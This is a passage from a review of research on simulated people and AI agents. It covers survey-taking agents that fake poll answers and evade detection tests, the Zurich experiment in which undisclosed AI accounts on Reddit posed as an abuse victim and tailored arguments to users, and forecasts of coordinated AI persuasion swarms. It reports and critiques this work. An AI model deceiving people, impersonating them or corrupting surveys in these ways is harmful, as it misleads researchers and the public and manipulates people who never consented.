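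Averaging polls gives some protection. Westwood also simulated an attack on five out of ten polls, with fewer than 30 false answers in each sample of 1,500. The attack moved each affected poll by up to about two points and the average by about one, which is still enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

Such agents can distort research even when no one intends harm, because an agent that can infer what the researcher hopes to find may well produce that result. Westwood repeated a well-known study of whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy, and asked the agent to guess the study's purpose. It guessed correctly 84.7% of the time in one version and 96.3% in the other.

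### How many are there in real surveys?

David Rothschild and four co-authors argue in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) that Westwood showed such an agent can complete a survey, but not that it can get into a commercial panel and stay there. An agent on a managed panel needs an account with a credible history and has to avoid checks for coordinated activity across many surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't test his claims. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their letter. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Westwood acknowledges that fake respondents would have to be sampled, and that polls which recruit by random dialling or by postal address are probably immune.

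The best measurement so far is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five tests that people nearly always passed and agents often failed. They then ran a survey on seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five.

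| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard (MTurk) | 100 | 41.0% |

These estimates may be too high, because a person who looks up an answer or pastes in text can also fail the tests. They could be too low if more capable agents went undetected, though Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely. The tests caught every agent that independent experts built without knowing the tests. They never caught one agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1.

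That cost would deter people who take surveys for money, but it would be less likely to deter a government or a campaign. At $6.23 each, the 52 false answers in Westwood's worst case would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting the accounts onto a panel.

A study funded by Prolific had a more reassuring result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Most of the flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from older scripted bots. The researchers had picked participants with high approval ratings, which would lower the count. Westwood noted that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders can't examine its detection tool. Both studies found MTurk to be by far the worst source, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant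 difference between Prolific's respondents and people tested in person.

People who use chatbots to write their own answers may be a bigger problem than agents that work alone. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with such a question. Copying doesn't prove AI use, but it has few other obvious explanations. Fraud by people is older than either problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher describes an international trade in MTurk worker identification numbers. The apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English.

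Individual cases are usually hard to confirm. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a striking one, in which researchers expected about 60 responses to an online survey. They had 32 after three weeks, and in the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334. The jump is well documented, but the researchers only suspect that most of the new responses came from AI, though their suspicion is reasonable.

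### AI accounts in a Reddit forum

In the clearest case of synthetic people placed among real ones, University of Zurich researchers used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The forum didn't allow undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators only afterwards. The moderators told the members in April 2025.

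Some accounts claimed experiences that gave their arguments weight. One posed as a rape victim, another as a counsellor for abuse victims, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

The evidence for the deception is very strong, since the researchers admitted it and the comments had been public. There is much weaker evidence that the AI comments were more persuasive than human ones. In a draft, the researchers reported that AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often, as measured by the forum's own system for marking successful arguments. They decided not to publish after the protests, so the claim never went through peer review.

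The researchers defended the study by saying that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that the study would have been impossible if people had known. Ethics committees turn down many experiments that would also be impossible if people knew. Members had taken part in an experiment without agreeing to, and some may have discussed abuse with an invented victim.

### The forecast of coordinated swarms

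In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a larger version of this danger. They expect that one operator will be able to run a great many AI accounts that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate with each other and adapt to how people respond. Such a swarm could make a fringe view look common, and it would influence people mainly through this apparent agreement, because people take account of what others seem to believe.

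This is a forecast, and the Zurich experiment supports only part of it. The experiment showed that AI accounts can pass as people in a busy forum for months. The accounts did not work together towards a political end, and nobody measured whether opinion across the forum changed. The naming games in Bin Tareaf's comparison offer some support for the group effect, since a determined minority of the people playing could overturn an established name. But people care far more about their politics than about an arbitrary name, so opinion in a real forum may be harder to change.

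Whether people expect to meet agents also matters. Members of an ordinary forum have good reason to assume that other members are people, unlike visitors to Moltbook, a network set up for AI agents.

### Trying messages on a simulated audience

Simulation can also help someone choose what to say to real people. The prediction study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues suggests this is feasible for short messages, since GPT-4 was good at predicting which ones would have larger effects. A propagandist could use such a ranking to choose more persuasive messages, as could a health charity.

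Heartland Forward's poll is partly a documented example, and a fairly harmless one, because the simulation tested who should deliver the message and how to frame it, as well as support for policies. Physicians and nurses were the messengers that majorities trusted in every audience, and 60.1% of the simulated respondents would feel more confident if the issue were handled in a bipartisan way. Olivia Walton, who founded the maternal health centre behind the campaign, told Axios that a national effort would be less well received than its state-led plan. Her view fits the simulated results, but the documents don't show whether the results shaped the plan or only agreed with it.

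There is much less evidence about political campaigns. The Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin that if campaigns use the method, "people are keeping it incredibly quiet". Rehearsal is hard to document because the public sees only the final message, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that manipulators aren't doing it.

Hagner had also heard that early experiments couldn't get simulated respondents to be as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. A campaign that relied on simulated respondents would probably underestimate how angrily people might react.

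Simulated platforms have the same double use. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025), the aim is to change how a network ranks posts and then measure effects such as the amount of outrage or hate speech. Regulators could use this to find a ranking that lowers outrage, but others could use it to look for one that raises it.

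### People depicted but never asked

A simulated poll can harm the people it depicts even if every reader knows that it is simulated. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. When asked to speak as a member of a group, the models tended to answer more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members, and their answers varied less than those of real members. Changing the prompts reduced these problems but did not remove them.

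This matters for claims such as Heartland Forward's finding that 51.1% of Black respondents are extremely concerned about maternal mortality, compared with 28.8% of white respondents. The direction is plausible, since Black women in the US face about three times white women's risk of maternal death. But a model could produce the gap from the stereotype that maternal mortality is a Black issue, and readers can't tell from the published figures whether it did. The figures would also leave out anything Black women might have said that the model didn't predict.

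Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) object more broadly in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that taking part in research gives people some say in what others conclude and decide about them, and that simulating them takes this away. On this view, more accurate models don't solve the problem. A council might learn where to put a ramp from a perfect simulation of a disabled resident, but the resident would still have had no chance to object to the plan or to the question the council asked.

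Consent is also an issue for the people whose words are used to build a simulation. Münker and colleagues built their imitators from political posts and replies on X, including 17.8 million English replies from ordinary users and 185,000 German ones. Researchers who collect public posts at that scale do not normally ask the people who wrote them, and after filtering, this team kept the most active users. The imitation was also uneven between languages. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the real text, replies from the best English model scored 0.239 and those from its German counterpart 0.021. The smaller supply of German text is a likely reason, and many minorities would have even less.

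### What simulation can spare people

The strongest case for simulation is that some experiments shouldn't be done on people. A researcher testing whether a new ranking algorithm would spread hatred would otherwise have to expose real users to it. Münker and colleagues point out that a simulation can test such algorithms without involving anyone. In the Zurich case, a simulated forum would have deceived nobody, though its answer would have been worth little without human data to check it. Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulation that only reproduces a known pattern can't be used to test an intervention, which is the purpose of a risky experiment.

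Using simulated respondents is easier to defend when real people still answer the final survey. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a question about trust in scientists. The same answer can mean two different things, because a scientist is rating colleagues while somebody who thinks science has become political is rating a political camp. Researchers can use simulated respondents to find this problem before they recruit anyone. In a comparison with human pilot studies, simulated respondents produced more new criticisms of higher quality, at similar or lower cost.

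Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* similarly reports that simulation is suitable for exploratory work but that measurement needs people. Prolific earns its money from human respondents, but the evidence on validity supports the same conclusion.

### Rules in late 2026

Under US federal rules, a study that only simulates people usually needs no **research ethics review**, because a human subject must be a living individual. An experiment that sends AI accounts into a forum does involve human subjects, namely the forum's users. Committees can allow deception where the risk is small, but Zurich's committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, though this advice wasn't binding. The university later announced a stricter review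 process.

Polling bodies have mostly addressed terminology and labelling. The clearest rule so far is the June 2026 *Code of Ethics* of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters. Under the code, AI-generated answers are not research "participants", a purported study of public opinion that includes them must identify them, and the words "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come mainly from people. By that standard, Heartland Forward's release, published three months earlier, would have needed a different name.

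AAPOR doesn't reject the technology. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report it commissioned, covers three uses of AI respondents. Ricottone's notes list these as testing a questionnaire in advance, filling in missing answers and producing synthetic data. The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, is also working out how its code applies to the technology. Courtright's *Code in Action* describes the aim as deliberate and transparent adoption, without slowing innovation. Such codes mainly bind those who choose to join, and start-ups and think tanks don't have to. FiftyPlusOne applies a more direct sanction by leaving synthetic and mixed polls out of its averages.

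The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An operation like the one in Zurich would breach this rule if the Act covers it, but the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the scope of that exemption is debatable. Somebody who runs a swarm to manipulate an election is unlikely to comply.

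A second duty requires publishers to disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A simulated poll that people write up and edit would probably escape this duty, even though its numbers came from agents. The Act also fits automated survey-takers badly, because they fill in web forms and may never interact with a person. In both cases, protection comes mainly from the pollsters' codes and the survey platforms' own checks.

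## Systems that do both: simulated people inside task systems

Hybrid systems use simulated people to get a task done, which is why the surveys classify them inconsistently. For example, a company might test its customer-service agent on simulated customers. This deceives nobody, but the test can still mislead the company because the agent's score depends on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. Hybrid systems vary widely in how much they depend on the simulated people being realistic.

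### Customers who test an agent

A user simulator is an agent that plays the customer while another agent is being tested or trained. τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent under test can look up and change records in a company database and has to follow the company's policies. The user simulator works from a description of what the customer wants. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the right state and scores the agent 1 or 0.

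In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks in place of a simulator, with three separate groups each covering every task once. They also ran the tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in its success rate has to come from the customers.

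The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people as customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient one. Its failure rate with that model was 22.2% instead of 36.4%, so a developer who relied on it would miss about four failures in ten. With each of four models trained specifically to imitate users or other people, the agent's success rate was lower than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task descriptions, not to greater realism.

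The simulated customers were wordier and politer than people, and quicker to try something else when a conversation went badly:

| Customers' messages | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
| Express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
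| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Details such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human playing the customer typed fragments, such as a name and a postcode, and gave information only when the agent asked for it. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, supplied everything in full sentences and finished in three.

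Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the cause. The simulators that behaved most like people were not always the ones that gave the most realistic success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rates, compared across groups of easier and harder tasks, were as close to the human ones as one group of participants was to another. Yet it scored only 60.3 out of 100 on an index of overall resemblance to people, where people themselves score 92.7 and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. (The index averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for success rates and one for the ratings that simulators give.)

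More capable models aren't always better at simulating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. OpenAI's GPT series was the only one in which resemblance to people rose reliably with general ability.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person didn't work either, at least in one small trial. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

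The human side of the comparison has weaknesses too. The participants were acting, and one who forgets a detail of an invented order can make the agent fail in a way that a real customer wouldn't. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants had played the part badly. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, but one of the researchers considered 6 of those acceptable. The filter therefore probably removed some people who were merely awkward, the kind of customer that simulators lack.

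### Customers who judge an agent

Simulated customers can also rate the service. Zhou and colleagues had people fill in a short survey after each conversation and had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations.

GPT-5.1 rated the experience far more generously than people did. Its average rating for whether the agent seemed human-like was 1.11 steps higher than people's on a three-point scale, a gap of more than half the scale's range. Its average for whether the customer would use the agent again was 0.83 steps higher on a five-point scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

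The automatic score of 1 or 0 didn't match people's opinions well either. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. Some of this mismatch comes from faults in the score, which can't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal. But participants judged mainly from the conversation, and a customer can leave satisfied even though the agent has changed the wrong order. A company therefore needs both customers' ratings and a check of the database.

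### Which customers the simulators resemble

A second comparison of simulated users with people found errors that depend on who the customer is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work through 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users to tasks where it always did. This selection fixes the agent's success rate with simulated users at 50% across the 18 tasks.

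The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was therefore almost exactly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. The gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the smaller of those two groups had only 22 people. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

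Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks, where the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users and never with simulated ones. This finding is less secure than it looks because they defined the hardest tasks as those with no success in five simulated runs. An agent that can solve a task 15% of the time will fail five times in a row in 44% of cases (0.85^5). Some of these tasks were probably easier than they seemed, and the agent would likely have solved some of them in new runs, even with simulated users.

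The choice of simulator also affected the success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that changed its simulator between two versions of its agent could easily mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

### How an error of validity becomes an error of correctness

An invented example shows how the mistake travels. Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of cooperative customers and 50% of the others. If c is the share of customers who cooperate:

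success rate = 0.9 × c + 0.5 × (1 − c)

Suppose a company tests an agent that succeeds on 90% of requests from cooperative customers and 50% of requests from the rest. If 95% of the simulated customers cooperate, the agent scores 88% (0.855 + 0.025). If only 70% of real customers cooperate, it succeeds 78% of the time (0.63 + 0.15). The company has made an error of validity, because its simulated customers misrepresent real ones. This leads to an error of correctness, because the company believes the agent gets 12% of requests wrong when the true figure is 22%.

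The error can also make the company choose the wrong agent. Suppose a second agent succeeds with 86% of cooperative customers and 75% of the others.

| | Simulated customers (95% cooperate) | Real customers (70% cooperate) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 88% | 78% |
| Second agent | 85% | 83% |

The company would pick the first agent and lose five points in use.

If the company knew that 70% of its customers cooperate, it could correct the score by reweighting its existing results for cooperative and uncooperative customers. But only 10 of every 200 simulated customers are uncooperative, and an estimate of 50% from 10 conversations has a margin of error of about 31 points. The company would need to simulate many more uncooperative customers, and they would have to be difficult in the ways that real ones are.

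Training makes the problem worse because the agent adapts to whoever it practises with. An agent trained with these simulated customers would meet an uncooperative one in only one of every twenty conversations, so it would gain little by getting better at handling them.

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, propose using language models as stand-ins for human partners when training other agents. They tested this with a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together for five points each or settle for a hare worth one. They compared the models' choices with those of two expert judges and 30 ordinary participants on 15 board layouts. The two larger models agreed with the judges at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, while the participants agreed with the judges at only 0.07, barely above chance.

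Justus and Baber treat the models' agreement with experts as a strength, which it is if the aim is a good player. It's a defect if the models are standing in for ordinary teammates, because an agent that practises with near-experts may be unprepared for partners who chase the wrong animal. The "hyper-accuracy" of simulated survey respondents is a similar problem. Adding a line such as "You are risk averse" to the prompt shifted the models' choices, which gives trainers some way to vary the partners.

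### A hospital where doctor agents practise

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Hospital*, ask outright whether a social simulation can make agents better at a task. Their hospital is modelled on Smallville. Agents play residents who fall ill, nurses who direct them to a department, and doctors who examine and treat them. The aim is to produce better doctor agents, who learn as follows:

1. The software picks a disease, and a language model writes a patient who has it, with an age, a medical history, symptoms and test results that fit a medical knowledge base.
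2. A doctor agent at first sees only the patient's basic details, medical history and symptoms. It chooses a test and gets the result, looks up similar past cases and any rules it has written for itself, and then decides on a diagnosis and a treatment.
3. If it is right, the case goes into its library. If it is wrong, it compares its answer with the correct one, writes a rule and tries again. It keeps the rule only if the second attempt succeeds.

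The underlying language model never changes, so everything the doctor learns is in the library and the rules. Both are in plain English, so a human physician could read them and remove a bad rule. This makes the doctor easier to control than if its learning altered the model itself.

In the first version, after treating 10,000 simulated patients with eight respiratory diseases, doctor agents correctly diagnosed 95.6% of simulated patients and chose the right treatment for 77.6%. A later version, *Agent Hospital* by Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), covers 339 diseases in 32 departments. In its cardiology department, accuracy on rheumatic heart disease rose from 9% to 82%. *OpenHospital* (2026), a similar project, reports smaller gains over 22 rounds of training, from 48% to 57% for diagnosis and from 58% to 62% for treatment.

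These figures all come from inside the simulations. A doctor agent that learns from patients generated from a knowledge base may only be learning how the software writes patients. Li and colleagues use a quality-control agent to check that each patient conforms to the knowledge base, which excludes nonsensical cases but also the unusual presentations that make diagnosis hard.

Li and colleagues used MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, to test whether the skills transfer. The trained doctors, which ran on GPT-4o, answered 92.2% correctly, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4o alone and 91.5% for the best competing method. On respiratory questions, accuracy generally rose as the doctors treated more patients, which suggests that practice helped.

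Li and colleagues call this a real-world evaluation, but it involves no patients. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of answers, whereas a physician has to get the facts from somebody who may be frightened, vague or wrong. The exam also wasn't fully independent of the simulation, because they drew up the hospital's list of departments by having GPT-4 sort MedQA's test questions by specialty. The simulated doctors didn't see the answers, but the hospital was built to cover what the exam covers. The doctors also read medical textbooks outside working hours, so part of their gain may come from reading.

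There is decent evidence that practice in a simulated hospital improves exam results by a few points, but these studies provide none that it improves patient care. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey that covers several simulated hospitals, likewise warns that success in simulated cases doesn't establish clinical validity. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that agents trained in a simulation are fit for use only if the simulation closely mirrors the real environment.

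### Traders, voters and buyers who produce a forecast

Another kind of hybrid uses a simulated population to make a forecast. Agents might trade with each other so that an investor can see the resulting price, or vote so that a campaign can decide where to spend money. The forecast is a number that will turn out right or wrong, like a task team's answer, but it comes from simulated people.

These systems can also be scored on how well their agents perform a task, which has little to do with forecasting. Chen and colleagues describe a simulated job fair whose developers score it by the share of suitable candidates the recruiters hire, and a simulated auction that ranks bidders by skill. A simulated recruiter could get a perfect score and still be a poor guide to whom real recruiters hire.

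There is little evidence on accuracy. Aaru's simulated voters had the wrong candidate ahead in four states in 2024, but those errors probably had a common cause and count for little more than one. GPT-4's success in ranking the effects of survey experiments is much stronger evidence. For markets, however, the failures of simulated groups in economic games are more relevant, because traders respond to each other constantly. Those failures are a reason to doubt that simulated markets are accurate.

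A forecaster can at least keep score, although it takes patience. Suppose a trading simulation predicts the market's direction correctly 55% of the time, when a coin would manage 50%. After n independent predictions, the margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

The margin of error on the simulation's measured accuracy falls to 5 points only after about 385 predictions, or a year and a half of trading days. Testing on past prices is quicker but unreliable, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. National elections happen only every few years, so waiting for enough of them is impractical.

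Acting on a forecast can also hide its errors. If a shop drops every product its simulated customers dislike, it will never find out which of them real customers would have bought.

### One office for chores and social life

Most environments for agents suit either tasks or social simulation. *INDOORWORLD* (Wu, Brudy and colleagues, 2025) supports both in a simulated office with rooms, furniture and machines. Architects might use it to try out a building. Every action changes the recorded state of the office, so an agent can't drink coffee if there is no cup. Agents in Smallville, by contrast, could talk about objects that didn't exist.

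In a task session, six agents (four janitors, an IT administrator and a receptionist) have one simulated hour to prepare for a company event, and must divide up the cleaning, repairs, catering and room booking themselves. In a simulation session, the agents have no assignment and act on their personalities and on needs such as food, drink and company, which grow more pressing with time. One experiment puts two, four or eight thirsty agents in an office with one or two drinks machines and measures how long it takes for all of them to get a drink. Another simulates an eight-hour day to compare two floor plans that have the same rooms in different positions.

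The two uses call for different agent designs. In early trials the agents kept dropping one chore to start another, so the researchers added a module that reminds an agent of what it is holding and what remains unfinished. This helps with the event, but it may make the agents less like office workers, who do sometimes leave chores unfinished. For the floor-plan experiment the researchers removed the module because there was no task to prioritise. Keeping it would also have meant testing the building with agents more single-minded than real staff.

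Twenty practising architects rated the realism of the differences between agents, such as their roles, strength and knowledge. Between 55% and 70% judged each difference to be realistic. These ratings measure how believable the agents' design is, not how they behave. An architect who wants to know whether a second coffee machine would shorten the queue needs to compare the simulation with a real office, though a simple comparison would probably be enough. Queues depend largely on how many people want coffee and how long a cup takes, and the software can take both from measurements without any insight into human nature.

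### Rehearsing with simulated colleagues

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps a person organise a seminar series by e-mailing speakers. Mistakes are awkward because sent e-mails cannot be taken back, so the user first practises the whole process with simulated speakers. Each simulated day takes a minute or two.

The user writes a line about each speaker, such as that one is very busy and often ignores e-mail. An agent then proposes a plan, names the rule it is following and drafts the messages, and the user approves or edits each step. In the worked example, one simulated speaker asks to present by video. No rule covers this, so the agent stops and asks the user, who allows it, and the decision becomes a rule. The rules, e-mail templates and stopping points then carry over to the real invitations.

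Most of this doesn't require the simulated speakers to be accurate. The user needs to meet a fair range of awkward situations in advance, but doesn't need to learn how often they occur. However, one of the starting rules advises asking reluctant speakers for more dates, because "They will probably reply more if you beg". Agreeable simulated speakers are likely to confirm this claim about people whether or not it's true, so the rehearsal is least trustworthy as a guide to how hard to press real speakers.

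Long and colleagues tested the system with ten people over two days in a laboratory and in three real deployments. Over time, the participants became more comfortable delegating work and relied on the system more, though they still wanted control in unusual cases. This comfort is good only if the system is reliable, and rehearsing with pleasant simulated speakers could make people comfortable even if it isn't. Having the user approve each message is a better safeguard because it works even if the rehearsal was unrealistic.

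### Which checks a hybrid needs

A hybrid needs the same checks for correctness and control as any task system. It may also need a full check of validity, depending on whether anyone can test the finished product without the simulated people.

| Use of simulated people | Test that doesn't rely on them | Check of their realism |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an agent | Conversations with real customers | Full, because their behaviour produces the score |
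| Training an agent | Real cases that played no part in the training | Lighter, if somebody runs that test |
| Forecasting | The outcome, if it ever arrives | Full for any forecast that people act on before then |
| Comparing building designs | Measurements in a finished building | Full for whatever separates the designs |
| Rehearsal | The user's approval of each real action | Light |

A simulation used for training needs fewer checks if the resulting skill is tested directly. If a doctor agent diagnosed real patients well under supervision, it wouldn't matter that its practice patients were crude. Agent Hospital lacks that test, so the evidence for its doctors' skill depends on an exam and on how realistic the simulated patients are.

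A simulated score can't avoid the problem this way, but a company doesn't have to repeat every simulated conversation with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly on simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and both easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking of the agents holds. In the invented example, 200 conversations with real customers would put the first agent's success rate at 78%, give or take 6 points, which is enough to rule out the 88% from the simulation. Those customers should also reflect the people the company serves, because Seshadri and colleagues' simulated average would have looked accurate if checked only against speakers of Standard American English.

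## Laboratory experiments on how groups of AI agents behave

Bin Tareaf found that the largest Qwen3 model cooperated far more often than people do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is evidence against using the model to simulate people. For a company whose agents run on that model and negotiate with each other, the same result indicates how those agents may behave, and the comparison with people hardly matters.

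Wu and colleagues explain the first reading by noting that if simulated behaviour differs systematically from human behaviour, any pattern in it may be an artefact of the language model. Researchers who study an AI agent society, meaning a population of agents studied as AI agents, make no claim about people, so they want to find these artefacts. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, want to make this a separate field, in which researchers observe what agents do in a given setting and test hypotheses by changing the setting. They still compare agents with people, though, and eight of the 29 findings about individual agents in their summary table describe the behaviour as "human-like".

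When researchers study AI agents to learn about the agents themselves rather than about people, they do not need to show that the agents resemble people, but the agents in the laboratory must resemble the ones that companies deploy.

### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, state that their agents are not proxies for human participants. They used the naming game that Bin Tareaf later adapted. The software repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its last five encounters, and the prompt mentioned one partner but not the group. Every agent in a population ran on the same model, either Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

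Every model's populations settled on a single letter, most within 15 rounds, and so did a population of 200. Agents did not always cooperate, and some accepted a loss to lower their partner's score.

A group of agents can consistently settle on one letter even when the agents individually show no detectable preference. In a version of the experiment with only the letters Q and M, Flint Ashery and colleagues first asked Llama 3.1 to choose 10,000 times with an empty memory, and it picked M 5,079 times. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M.

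The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but with M and Q swapped should have chosen Q equally often, but did so only 45.1% of the time. Differences like this favour M from the third encounter onwards, and each new success with M increases them. Testing the agents one at a time, before they had met any others, would not have revealed the bias.

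The effect is very clear for the Llama models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26 of 40 populations chose the favoured letter, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added committed agents, which always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that changed the whole group's choice.

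| Model and group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 48 agents | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1, 24 agents | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24 agents | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2, 24 agents | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q on their own. The Llama 3 row isn't fully comparable, because those agents had a shorter memory and the researchers ran each condition only three times. Even so, the range is very wide. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point is about 25%, so someone who relied on that figure could greatly overestimate how many hijacked agents a system can tolerate.

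### Sharing a fishery

Every agent in the naming game gains from a match, but in shared-resource games the agents' interests conflict. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a platform on which agents draw on a common resource and must limit their use to keep it from collapsing. Even groups using the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and only the largest models ever did so. Communication between the agents was key to success.

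Each group has five agents running on the same model. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), researchers can add a hint to the prompt that the fish stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The hint addresses one possible reason for collapse, that agents can't foresee the consequences of their catch.

Newer models also do poorly, and a lack of foresight is only part of the reason. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needs seven fish a round for 12 rounds, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity.

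In the easy setting, the lake holds 100 fish. The agents can take 50 a round indefinitely and need only 35, but just 52.5% of groups reached the end without anyone starving. This looks much like the 2024 result, but Rehm's rules are different and his figure is an average over eight models, so the two results can't be used to judge whether models have improved.

Rehm then let agents write laws as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and showed voters its effects, and proposals that won a majority became law. With laws, survival in the easy setting rose to 75.0%. This result is promising but not firm, because it loses statistical significance after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.035 before correction, p = 0.211 after).

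In the hardest setting, the lake's capacity falls to 56 fish. If five agents catch 7 each, 21 fish remain and double to 42. After the next catch, 7 remain and double to 14, too few to feed everyone in the third round. If four agents catch 7 each, 28 remain and double back to 56, so they can fish indefinitely. Laws barely helped in this setting, raising survival from zero to 2.5%.

The agents recognized the solution but rarely adopted it. Of 2,171 proposals across all settings, 16.9% would have expelled a member named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed. Agents also protected themselves. For example, those running Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own bills 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named the bill's author.

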